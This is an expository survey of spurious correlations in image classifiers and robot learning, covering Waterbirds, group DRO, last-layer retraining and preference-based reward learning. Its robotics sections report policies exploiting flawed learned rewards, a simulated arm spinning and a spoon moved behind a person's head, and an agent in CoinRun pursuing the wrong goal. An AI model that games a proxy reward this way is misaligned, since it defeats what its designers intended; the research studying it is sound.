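Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset, which many later studies use. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and pelicans, from landbirds. In the 4,795 training pictures, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land. Only 56 pictures show waterbirds on land, the smallest group. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

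Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet50, a standard image network pretrained on other photographs, until it classified every training picture correctly. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, with the four groups weighted as in training, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The average can stay high because small groups have little weight in it. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the average, so misclassifying 40% of them lowers it by less than half a percentage point.

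Waterbirds on land are a failure region for such a classifier, but a search by background alone could miss it. If the classifier got 40% of the 56 waterbirds on land wrong, that would add about 22 errors across roughly 3,550 pictures with land backgrounds, or 0.6%.

Sagawa and colleagues found a larger gap in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which nobody had planted the correlation. Only 1,387 of its 162,770 training pictures show blond men. A network trained to recognise blond hair had an accuracy of 94.8% on average and 41.1% on the worst group.

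### Two skews in the training data

In Colored MNIST, a model must use colour to maximise training accuracy, because a quarter of the labels are wrong and colour carries information about them that the digit lacks. In Waterbirds, the bird alone determines the label, so the background adds no information. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why trained models still use the background.

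Nagarajan and colleagues started with a simplified case. Shape is a single number, +1 or −1, and always gives the right label. Background is another number that usually agrees with it. The training data then consist of four points at the corners of a rectangle. A *max-margin classifier* puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points, which here means halfway between the two shapes, so it ignores the background no matter how strong the correlation is. They also identified two properties of real data that change this result.

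They call the first a *geometric skew*. A linear classifier needs larger weights to separate a larger set of real pictures by the same margin, probably because a larger set contains more hard cases. The max-margin classifier is the one with the smallest weights that still separates every picture by a margin of at least one. It could separate them all by shape, which requires weights of total size $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$. Or it could use the background for the majority and shape only for the exceptions, which requires shape weights of size $\|w_{\text{min}}\|$. Waterbirds has only about 240 exceptions, so relying on the background allows much smaller weights. With $r=\|w_{\text{min}}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ and the background coded as +1 or −1, the weight on the background satisfies

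$$1-2\sqrt{r}\ \le\ w_{\text{background}}\ \le\ \frac{1}{r}-1$$

If $r$ is 0.01, the background's weight is at least 0.8. Switching the background then lowers a picture's margin by at least 1.6, so the classifier misclassifies a picture it previously got right with a margin of one. If the exceptions are about as hard to separate as the whole set, $r$ is close to one and the background's weight must be close to zero.

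The other property, a *statistical skew*, matters because training stops after a finite time. At the first step, the loss is about the same on every picture, so the step moves the background's weight in proportion to $2p-1$, where $p$ is the share of pictures in which the background matches the label (0.9 for $p=95\%$). Later steps could undo this change, but they get smaller as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the background's influence relative to shape shrinks only in proportion to $1/\ln t$, where $t$ is the training time. Halving the influence that remains after 1,000 steps would therefore take about a million steps.

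To isolate the statistical skew in neural networks, researchers made two copies of every picture, one in which a planted feature matched the label and one in which it did not. They then duplicated the matching copies until they outnumbered the others ten to one. Duplication doesn't move any data point, so it can't create a geometric skew. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the planted feature, both for handwritten digits and for small photographs with a coloured line added.

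The proofs cover linear classifiers in tasks where shape fully determines the label and is unrelated to the background among images with the same label. In these tasks, a classifier trained on data with neither skew doesn't rely on the background. Networks can also fail when the experimenter plants no correlation. Nagarajan and colleagues tinted most pictures of cats and dogs blue and the rest green, regardless of the animal. When they tinted every test picture green, a network's accuracy fell by at least 20 percentage points. They traced the drop to a correlation between the label and a pattern, invisible to people, in the difference between two colour channels.

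### Simple features and starved gradients

Training also favours features that are simple to use, a tendency known as *simplicity bias*. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary needed to classify with it. In one experiment, they made images with a handwritten digit above a photograph of a vehicle. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so either half was enough to determine the class. After training, they replaced one half of each test image with a random digit or vehicle. The networks' accuracy fell to chance when the digits were random but stayed the same when the vehicles were, so their answers depended only on the digits.

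Shah and colleagues found that a network trained on artificial data can rely entirely on a simple feature that is right at most 95% of the time, even when more complex features are always right. Neither averaging several networks nor training on deliberately disturbed inputs solved the problem. The networks also remained confident when all the complex features contradicted the simple one. A failure predictor with this bias could confidently call a trip safe because of the wall colour, even when several other readings indicated water.

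Evidence for simplicity bias comes largely from artificial pictures like these because it is easier to say what their features are, as Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*. They give a general definition of a feature and show that networks with one hidden layer have this bias.

*Gradient Starvation* (2020) offers a mechanism that explains why learning one feature can stop a network from learning another. With the usual loss for classification, a picture's influence on the next training step is proportional to

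$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

where $m$ is the margin by which the network already gets it right. At a margin of zero this is 0.5, and at a margin of five it is 0.007. Suppose a network learns the background first and soon classifies 95% of the birds with a large margin. Those pictures also show the birds' shapes, but they now have almost no influence on training. The remaining pictures still do, but a large network can memorise a few hundred exceptions. This fits the results of Sagawa and colleagues, whose network was right on every exception in training but on only 60% of new pictures in the worst group.

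The paper defines the effect precisely. Feature $i$ starves feature $j$ if strengthening $i$ in the data weakens the trained network's response to $j$. The proof that this happens covers two interacting features of unequal strength, in networks wide enough to behave almost like linear models. The proposed remedy, *spectral decoupling*, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with one on large outputs $\hat y$:

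$$\sum_i \log\big(1+e^{-y_i\hat y_i}\big)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \hat y_i^{\,2}$$

This discourages the network from building large margins with the first feature it learns, so the pictures keep some influence and the network can learn other features too. The paper also points out that starvation can be useful when the strongest feature is just as reliable in new data, because it keeps the network from fitting weaker features that hold only by chance.

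### How the optimiser changes which feature wins

An *optimiser* is the rule that turns the gradient of the loss into changes to a model's weights. Many optimisers rescale the gradient first, usually to speed up training. This step is called *preconditioning*. Yoshida and Nitanda (2025) proved in *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* that preconditioning can also change which features a model uses without changing its final error.

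Their theorem concerns a single artificial neuron trained to predict an outcome that depends equally on every direction in the data, once each is scaled to the same variance. They rescale the gradient by the covariance matrix of the inputs raised to a power $p$, where $p=0$ gives ordinary gradient descent. The neuron ends with the same loss for every $p$, but a larger $p$ makes it more sensitive to directions in which the inputs vary a lot. If training starts from very small weights, the neuron becomes sensitive almost entirely to the direction with the most variance when $p$ is above −1, and to the direction with the least when $p$ is below −1. Two models trained on the same data could therefore reach the same error while responding to different features.

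In the experiments, accuracy under distribution shift improved when the optimiser emphasised directions with about as much variance as the stable features. An engineer who doesn't know which features are stable can't choose the optimiser this way. A background that fills most of a picture probably varies more than the shape of a beak, so ordinary gradient descent may often favour the background.

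In *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared optimisers on artificial data with 3,124 inputs, many of them irrelevant. In one task, each example had one active pair of signs out of three possible pairs, and the label depended on whether the two signs agreed. The rarest pair was active in 10% of examples. The data also included a planted cue that matched the label in training but not in testing. Zhang and Liu then repeated the training with the network's connections to the random background inputs frozen at their initial values, so the network still received those inputs but could not adapt to them. The table shows accuracy on the rarest pair.

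| Training | SGD with momentum | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connections trained | 55.6% | 56.0% | 67.6% |
| Background connections frozen | 84.9% | 88.6% | 84.4% |

In ordinary training, Muon had a clear advantage over the two older optimisers, but freezing removed it. Freezing improved results with every optimiser, and by far more than switching to Muon did.

In another task, which had no planted cue, all 20 optimiser configurations scored about 50% on the hardest examples, no better than guessing. Freezing the connections to irrelevant inputs raised the accuracy of the three main optimisers to 68–71%. Hiding those inputs only after training left accuracy near 50%. An engineer who suspects that some columns are distractors should therefore remove them before training, since removing them afterwards may not repair the predictor.

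Zhang and Liu knew which inputs were irrelevant because they had generated them, but they still could not always repair the network. In a task that combined several kinds of cue and noise, accuracy on the hardest examples was near chance even after they removed every input unrelated to the label.

### Training on the worst group

If engineers know the distractor and have recorded it for each training picture, they can train directly for worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues call this *group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO. They form one group for each combination of label and background and minimise the loss in whichever group has the highest:

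$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $P_g$ for the pictures in group $g$. The algorithm repeats four steps.

1. Draw a picture from one of the groups and compute the loss $\ell$ on it.
2. Multiply that group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell}$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.
3. Rescale the weights of all groups so that they sum to one.
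4. Adjust the model to reduce the loss on the picture, by an amount proportional to the group's weight.

Training on the worst *environment* doesn't help if the spurious feature predicts the label in every environment. Training on the worst group avoids this problem here because the groups include the combinations where the correlation fails. A classifier that relies on the background does badly on waterbirds on land, so training raises that group's weight until the model improves on it.

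The method can fail when a large network fits every training picture perfectly. The loss is then close to zero in all groups, so the algorithm has no high-loss group to focus on. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a penalty on large weights, up to 10,000 times the usual strength, which prevented a perfect fit. They also tried adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to the loss of each group with $n_g$ pictures, because performance on small groups tends to be worse on new data than in training. This addition is about eight times as large for waterbirds on land as for landbirds on land.

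| Training | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% | 94.8% | 41.1% |
| Group DRO | 97.4% | 76.9% | 94.7% | 41.1% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 95.8% | 37.8% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% | 93.5% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO, strong penalty and adjustment | 93.7% | 90.5% | 93.4% | 87.8% |

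The penalty helps only in combination with group DRO. With ordinary training, it prevents the network from fitting every picture, and the average loss rises least when the network fails on the rare ones.

A simpler alternative is to sample training examples equally often from every group. After a wider search for good settings, equal sampling reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On a language task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, it scored 64.8%, slightly below ordinary training (66.4%) and far below group DRO (77.7%).

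The method can still help when the groups are only approximately right. In one CelebA experiment, Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender with a related property, whether the person wore lipstick, and added four distractors such as glasses and smiling, which made 64 groups. Accuracy in the worst of the four original groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the groups used gender itself and 37.8% with ordinary training. But each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of groups. Ten properties and two labels would make 2,048 groups, with about two Waterbirds pictures in each.

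### Retraining only the last layer

The last layer of an image classifier computes a weighted sum of the features from the earlier layers. A classifier that relies on the background may have failed to learn the bird's shape, or it may have learned the shape and given it too little weight. Researchers can distinguish these cases with a method called Deep Feature Reweighting.

1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way.
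2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Train a new last layer on separate pictures, usually chosen so that the background no longer predicts the label.

According to Zhang and Liu, the original work on last-layer retraining showed that it can restore accuracy on subgroups even when the earlier layers learned from data with a spurious correlation. The earlier layers stay frozen during retraining, so if worst-group accuracy rises, they must already have contained the information.

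*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested the method without group labels. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 69.1% to 89.0%, so the network had evidently learned a great deal about the birds, but its original last layer used that information badly. Worst-group accuracy also rose on CelebA, from 57.6% to 73.7%, but fell slightly on the sentence task, from 66.4% to 63.8%. The retraining examples for the sentence task may not have been good enough to find the relevant information, so the drop doesn't prove that it was missing.

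Shah and colleagues' vehicle experiment also leaves this question open. Their networks gave the same answers whatever the vehicle was, but the earlier layers might still have contained vehicle information that a new last layer could use. An engineer can fix a badly weighted feature by training only a new last layer, but a missing feature requires retraining the whole network and perhaps collecting new data.

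### Correcting a classifier without group labels

Often nobody has recorded the distractor, or even knows what it is. One approach uses the classifier's errors to guess which pictures belong to neglected groups. *Just Train Twice*, a well-known example, trains a network, finds the training pictures it got wrong, and trains again with those pictures repeated. But Gourabathina and colleagues point out that many methods described as needing no group labels still use them to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

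Their own method, MARLA, corrects a trained classifier in four steps.

1. Train a network on 80% of the data and set aside the rest.
2. For each picture $i$ in the remaining 20%, note the probability $p_i$ that the network gives to the correct label, and weight the picture in proportion to $e^{\gamma(1-p_i)}$. Pictures on which the network does badly get more weight, and $\gamma$ sets how much more.
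3. Using these weights, find the $k$ directions in which the features entering the last layer vary most.
4. Learn a correction to the network's outputs that uses only those directions:

$$f_{\text{new}}(x)=f(x)+A^{\top}V_k^{\top}z(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the original output, $z(x)$ contains the features, $V_k$ contains the $k$ directions, and $A$ is the only part the method trains. Limiting training to these directions is important. When Gourabathina and colleagues retrained the whole last layer with the same image weights, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 82.0%, compared with 90.1% for MARLA.

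The next table shows worst-group accuracy when researchers choose the settings without group labels and when they use such labels for tuning.

| Method | Waterbirds, no group labels | Waterbirds, labels for tuning | CelebA, no group labels | CelebA, labels for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 69.1% | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 71.2% | 86.7% | 48.3% | 81.1% |
| MARLA | 90.1% | 90.7% | 82.8% | 85.0% |

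Without the labels, Just Train Twice loses most of its benefit on Waterbirds and does worse than ordinary training on CelebA. Some of the difference may come from the implementation, because the higher figures are from earlier publications and the lower ones are from new runs by Gourabathina and colleagues.

Pictures that the network gets wrong for an unrelated reason, such as an incorrect label, can mislead MARLA. It also needs examples of the failure among the pictures set aside, and it can't add a feature that the earlier layers didn't learn.

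Group DRO doesn't fully protect groups that are left out of it. Gourabathina and colleagues proved that in any population with at least two groups, at least one group meets one of two conditions when group DRO omits it. Either ordinary training is already an optimal solution for the remaining groups, or some optimal solution for them does worse on the omitted group than ordinary training would. In the warehouse, engineers who trained a predictor to do well for every box colour could make it worse in a wet aisle that nobody had listed as a group.

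### Separating the features inside a network

In *H-SPLID*, Miklautz, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to separate relevant from irrelevant features during training, again without group labels. Their algorithm alternates between two steps and divides the features entering the last layer into a *salient* part, which the classifier uses, and a *non-salient* part, which it ignores.

1. Hold the division fixed and train the network. Besides reducing classification error, training pulls the salient features of each class towards their class average and the non-salient features of all pictures towards one overall average. It also reduces the statistical dependence between the input and the salient features, and between the label and the non-salient features.
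2. Hold the network fixed and recompute the division. Each feature $i$ gets a score between zero and one:

$$\beta_i=\frac{\lambda_n T_i}{\lambda_s W_i+\lambda_n T_i}$$

$T_i$ is the feature's total spread over all pictures, $W_i$ is its spread within classes, and $\lambda_s$ and $\lambda_n$ are weights the engineer chooses. At the end, features that score above 0.5 count as salient.

The score is high for a feature that differs between classes but varies little within them. It works well when the irrelevant feature is unrelated to the label. Miklautz and colleagues trained a network to name the left digit in a pair. With ordinary training, accuracy fell from 97% to 32% when an attacker altered only the right digit. With H-SPLID, it fell only to 87%. In photographs of four kinds of animal, small adversarial changes to the background reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 34.4%. Accuracy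 under the same changes was 57.5% with H-SPLID and 43.0% with the best competing method.

A spuriously correlated feature is harder to remove. Suppose two classes are equally common and a feature encodes only the background, which matches the label 95% of the time. Then only 19% of the feature's spread is within classes. If $\lambda_s$ is four times $\lambda_n$, the feature's score is 0.57, so this step would classify the background as salient. Other parts of the training might still suppress it, but Miklautz and colleagues state that the method can't separate a feature from a context that always accompanies it.

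H-SPLID had mixed results on more natural pictures. On the ImageNet-9 benchmark, moving the objects onto random backgrounds lowered accuracy by 17.2 percentage points with H-SPLID and 22.8 points with ordinary training. The CounterAnimal benchmark divides wildlife photographs into those with typical backgrounds and those with unusual but plausible ones. H-SPLID scored 80.3% on typical backgrounds and 60.6% on unusual ones, compared with 78.3% and 58.4% for ordinary training. It was slightly more accurate on both, but the gap between them stayed at about 20 points.

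### What the benchmarks can detect

Specialised methods have done less well in comparisons across many datasets than in the experiments that introduced them. In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had also helped to propose invariant risk minimisation, tested many such methods under common conditions in a suite called DomainBed. Nagarajan and colleagues report that the results suggested ordinary training may be as competitive as the best alternatives. They add that this may only mean nobody has yet found a substantial improvement, and that it doesn't excuse the failures of ordinary training.

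Another possibility, raised by researchers in 2025, is that many benchmarks can't detect reliance on spurious features because accuracy in the training and test environments rises together. Suppose one classifier uses only a bird's shape and is right 90% of the time in both environments. Another uses only the background, which matches the label in 95% of the training pictures and 93% of the test pictures. The background classifier is more accurate on both sets, so it ranks higher on the benchmark. The test ranking reverses only if the background matches the label in fewer than 90% of the test pictures.

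Waterbirds and CelebA don't have this weakness when researchers report worst-group accuracy. With the strong penalty on CelebA, ordinary training had the higher average accuracy (95.8% against 93.5%) but a worst-group accuracy 49 points lower. This measure is deliberately severe because it measures accuracy when the correlation fails in the most harmful way. An actual new environment may contain only a few more exceptions than the old one, so DomainBed and worst-group tests can give different results for the same method and both be accurate.

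A remedy that succeeds on Waterbirds may still depend on which species appear in the minority group, the birds shown on unusual backgrounds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within that group, and most existing remedies then lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy. One method that had slightly outperformed the paper's own on the original data fell by about 35%. The paper's method held up better. These results suggest that some remedies had fitted the classifier to particular birds on unusual backgrounds without teaching it to ignore the background in general.

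### Distractors that nobody planted

In Waterbirds, the distractor is the background, which is known in advance, takes one of two values, and comes from a different photograph than the bird. Distractors in ordinary pictures rarely have any of these properties, so a remedy's success on Waterbirds is weak evidence that it will work elsewhere. Failure on Waterbirds is more informative, because a remedy that can't handle one known background is unlikely to handle dozens of unknown ones.

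Some methods can find a distractor that nobody has specified in advance. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) trained a network on half of a dataset until it classified every picture in that half correctly. They then continued training on the other half and recorded when the network began to misclassify pictures from the first. In a task with horses and aeroplanes, horses against the sky and aeroplanes against green backgrounds were among the first pictures to be misclassified. The network had apparently memorised these exceptions while relying on the background for the rest. Mislabelled pictures also tend to be misclassified early, so someone has to look at the pictures to tell which problem the method has found.

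Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, change the pictures directly, using an image generator whose internal controls correspond roughly to visible properties such as pose, lighting or glasses. Their system, DETECT, adjusts one control at a time and measures how much the classifier's output changes. A vision-language model, which can describe pictures in words, then classifies the altered property as relevant or irrelevant to the task. If an irrelevant property changes the output by more than a set amount, DETECT reports it as spurious. For a classifier that detects glasses, changing only the eyebrows or the sunlight sometimes caused an error.

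DETECT found such dependencies in classifiers with high overall accuracy. The kind of dependency varied with the model's architecture. Convolutional networks, which combine information from small patches of a picture, tended to rely on local details that often appear with the target. Transformers, which can relate distant parts of a picture from the first layer, tended to rely on the surroundings as a whole when trained on weak labels. Newer designs still have the problem, and an engineer can't assume that a distractor found in one model will matter in another.

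The generator can't always change one property alone. Adding glasses may also alter the shading around them or the shape of the eyebrows. When a change affects both a relevant property and something minor, Chen and colleagues treat the whole change as relevant. This rule reduces false alarms about spurious features, but it can miss a real one if the generator never changes it separately from the glasses.

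## Robots and game agents given irrelevant inputs

A robot's decisions affect which situations it meets next, whereas an image classifier that relies on the background gets some pictures wrong without changing which pictures come next. If the warehouse robot refuses red boxes, it makes no more trips with them and never collects evidence that those trips would have been safe. By contrast, a robot trained to seek out the situations its model rates highest tends to end up in ones the model overrates.

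In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries out actions and learns to favour those that earn a numerical reward. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward had been correct throughout, but during training the agent could earn it by heading for either the coin or the end of the level. Researchers call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*.

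### Learning a reward from comparisons

For many tasks, such as feeding a person well, nobody can easily write down the right reward. Engineers can instead show people two recordings of a robot, ask which they prefer, and train a *reward model* to agree with the answers. Developers of language models use the same method. Let $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ be the total rewards that the model gives to recordings $A$ and $B$. The usual assumption is that a person prefers $B$ with probability

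$$\frac{e^{r(B)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

Training adjusts the model to make the recorded answers as likely as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains a *policy*, a rule for choosing the robot's actions, to maximize the learned reward.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, tested this method on simulated robots. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a target. In the other two, a robot arm feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch on a person's arm. For each task, the researchers made 324 recordings by mixing an expert's actions with random ones, and compared all 52,326 possible pairs. Each task has a known true reward, which they used to decide which recording in each pair was better and later to judge the policies. They tested the reward models on 1,770 pairs from 60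 other recordings. They also trained policies directly on the true reward.

| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Itch scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The reinforcement learning step did not cause the failure, because in all three tasks the reward model scored the poor policy above the good one. In feeding, the poor policy scored 277 under the reward model but −27 under the true reward, while the good policy scored 124 and 129. More comparisons helped greatly only in feeding, where success rose from 5.7% with 780 comparisons to 43.7% with 7,140 and 60.3% with the full set.

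The accuracy figures are high because the test recordings came from the same mixture of expert and random actions as the training recordings. The policy then moved the robot into situations that were rare in those recordings. The sparsity theorem of Aaronson and colleagues applies only to new environments where the relevant features occur in familiar combinations. Optimising the policy breaks that condition here, even if nothing else about the robot's surroundings changes.

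### A spoon behind the head and a spinning arm

In the feeding task, the reward model receives the position of the spoon relative to the mouth. Let $d$ be this position in centimetres along a line from the front of the face to the back of the head, negative in front of the mouth and positive behind it. The true reward falls as the spoon gets further from the mouth, roughly as $-|d|$. In most of the recordings, the spoon approaches from the front, where $-|d|$ and $d$ are equal, so a model that rewards a larger $d$ ranks those recordings correctly. But when the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, $-|d|$ is −20 while $d$ is +20, which is higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth. The trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the head and even past it.

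A passive failure predictor with the same fault would miss a failure region, the space behind the head. It would cause harm only when the robot happened to enter that space, but a policy trained on the reward model steers the robot there.

The spoon's position matters for feeding, so it isn't a distractor. Removing distractors from the inputs did not help in this task because the model used the spoon's position in a form that is right on only one side of the mouth.

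Removing the distractors helped greatly in Reacher, where the true reward depends only on the distance from fingertip to target and the effort of moving. Five of the model's 13 inputs describe these two things. The other eight, the distractors, give the joints' angles and speeds and the target's location. Tien and colleagues removed the distractors step by step and found that the policy's performance fell almost linearly with the number that remained.

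With all the distractors present, the robot folded its arm and spun. The reward model correctly ranked recordings with a folded arm below recordings of a successful reach. But in the training recordings, faster rotation was correlated with slightly higher reward, and the model gave rotation speed a small positive weight. Suppose this weight is 0.01 points per unit of speed. A speed of 5 adds 0.05 points, too little to change many comparisons, but a speed of 500 adds 5 points at every step, which can outweigh everything else.

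Engineers who know which inputs are distractors can design a learner to ignore them. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025) added spurious features to CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. They report that an algorithm built to ignore such features reduced the resulting performance gap by at least 99.8%.

Leaving out a feature that matters can do as much damage as including distractors. In one version of the feeding task, Tien and colleagues left the food out of the reward model's inputs. The resulting policy brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. It succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97.3% when the reward model's inputs included the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without the food in its own inputs, so only the reward model needed that information.

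The form of the inputs matters too. In the itch-scratching task, the reward model's inputs contained enough information to determine whether the robot had scratched the right spot, but neither more comparisons nor a larger network made the policy succeed. Performance improved sharply when the researchers added a single input recording whether a scratch had occurred. This fits the earlier point that a rule can be sparse in one description of the data and complicated in another.

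Tien and colleagues tried two general remedies, and neither worked. The first penalised the policy for entering situations unlike those in the recordings, as estimated by a second network. The policy exploited weaknesses in this network as well, and performance got worse. The second remedy collected new comparisons during training. In each of 50 rounds, the researchers took ten recordings from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the old ones, and continued training the reward model and the policy. The reward model still did well on test comparisons, and the policy still did badly. This trial was preliminary and its training rounds were short, but new data from the situations the policy was entering should have been the most useful kind.

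In these experiments, test accuracy did not reliably predict which reward models would lead to bad policies. When the researchers added errors to the answers, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

### Asking for the reason

A comparison shows which of two recordings is better but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box large enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, a model that rewards red fits every answer. The paper's method, ReCouPLe, adds a short reason to the answer, such as "because the box is larger".

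One network turns each recording into a list of numbers, $\phi$. A language model turns the reason into another list of the same length, $\psi$. The method then splits $\phi$ into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel}=\frac{\phi\cdot\psi}{\|\psi\|^{2}}\,\psi,\qquad \phi_{\perp}=\phi-\phi_{\parallel}$$

The total reward is the sum of two parts. Training pushes the first part to account for the preference on its own. In the stricter of two versions, it also pushes the second part to give both recordings the same reward. This discourages the second part from rewarding red, because it would then give different rewards to a red box and a blue one.

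The network could still encode colour in the direction of the reason, since the sum above doesn't depend on what "larger" means. Training on several tasks makes this harder. Hwang and colleagues used four tasks with two cubes, in which the robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger one. The larger cube was always red in two tasks and always blue in the other two, but the reason was the same in all four. They swapped the colours and measured how often the reward model preferred the right recording. The table gives the results for models that learn from camera images.

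| Training | Pick | Push | Place | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task, no reasons | 16.7% | 61.0% | 46.0% | 5.3% |
| Four tasks, no reasons | 53.3% | 86.7% | 83.3% | 58.7% |
| Four tasks, reasons as an extra training signal | 80.7% | 96.7% | 94.7% | 83.3% |
| Four tasks, ReCouPLe (stricter version) | 96.0% | 100% | 100% | 98.0% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the model trained only on pulling must have followed colour almost every time. Much of the improvement came from combining tasks in which colour and size were linked in opposite ways. Data from several warehouses can reveal a spurious correlation in the same way. Including reasons helped most where combining tasks was not enough.

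Writing reasons takes people time, but the method doesn't need a reason for every comparison. On the picking task without images, the stricter version of the method was right 82.0% of the time after the colour swap. It scored 78.3% with reasons for only a quarter of the comparisons, while a model trained on this task without reasons scored 54.0%.

These tests are more demanding than the ones Tien and colleagues' reward models passed, because they break the correlation on purpose. Policies trained on ReCouPLe's rewards also succeeded more often after the swap than policies trained on competing methods' rewards. But all the experiments were run in simulation, and software generated both the answers and the reasons. A real person may give a vague or mistaken reason, and the method would then tie the reward to the wrong feature.

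### Moving the laptop instead of the robot

People can also correct a robot by hand. Suppose someone pushes a robot arm away from a laptop on a table. The push also moves the arm away from the table's edge, lengthens its path and changes its posture, and any of these could have been the purpose. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the person instead move objects in a virtual copy of the scene, while the robot repeats the same movement, until that movement becomes acceptable. Because the movement stays the same, only the moved objects can explain why it became acceptable.

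In the main test, a cup stands next to the laptop, and the robot should avoid only the laptop. When the researchers moved the robot away from both, all four models they compared marked the area around both objects as bad, and none learned which object mattered. The area around the cup is a false failure region created by confounding, because the two objects are always close together.

Moving the laptop away and leaving the cup gave better evidence, but this helped only the one model of four whose inputs could express the difference. That model learned roughly the right area. Its inputs give each object's type and its position relative to the robot's gripper, so moving the laptop to the left changes them in the same way as moving the gripper to the right. Two models that had to learn such relations marked too wide an area. The fourth, from earlier work, could not connect the problem with the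 laptop at all.

Editing the scene is an experiment, like repainting boxes in the warehouse, but the person still has to guess which object to move. Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves, so their results don't show how well ordinary users would make them.

### The bookshelf experiment

In *imitation learning*, a policy learns to copy human demonstrations, without a reward. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to find the demonstrations that make such a policy fail. In one experiment, a real robot arm had to take a particular book from a shelf. It had to pull horizontally if the book was on its own, but vertically if another book lay on top, to keep the upper book from falling. The researchers collected 120 demonstrations.

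| | White background | Dark background |
|---|---|---|
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

Both movements were equally common overall, but three quarters of the demonstrations against a white background showed a horizontal pull. The background doesn't affect how a book should be pulled out, so it is a distractor. The policy succeeded in 44% of 25 test runs against the white background. It often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top, and the top book fell.

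A natural way to investigate these failures is to compare failed runs with successful ones, which an earlier method, Demo-SCORE, automates. It trains a classifier to distinguish situations in failed runs from those in successful runs, then discards demonstrations that resemble the failures. According to Agia and colleagues, the classifier appears to have associated failure with the stacked book. It could hardly have detected the real cause, because the background was white in both failed and successful runs.

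"Another book on top" is a mislabelled failure region. The robot may well have failed more often when another book was on top, since a horizontal pull does no harm when the book is alone. But every demonstration against the dark background showed a vertical pull, so the policy would probably have handled the same stack correctly there. "Another book on top, against a white background" fits the cause. The wrong label could also lead to the wrong repair. If an engineer discarded the 20 demonstrations with a stacked book and a white background, the remaining demonstrations against white would all show horizontal pulls, and the spurious correlation between background and pull direction would become perfect.

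CUPID uses an *influence function*, which estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The method has five steps.

1. Train a policy on all the demonstrations.
2. Run it several times, and score each run $R=1$ for a success or $R=-1$ for a failure.
3. Take each action $a'$ that the robot chose in a situation $s'$, and each moment $(s,a)$ of each demonstration. Estimate how much extra weight on that moment would have raised the log-probability of the robot's action:

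$$I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a)$$

4. Combine these numbers into one total for each demonstration $\xi$, using the $m$ runs $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_m$ of $T$ steps each:

$$I(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R_i}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\ \sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}I\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)$$

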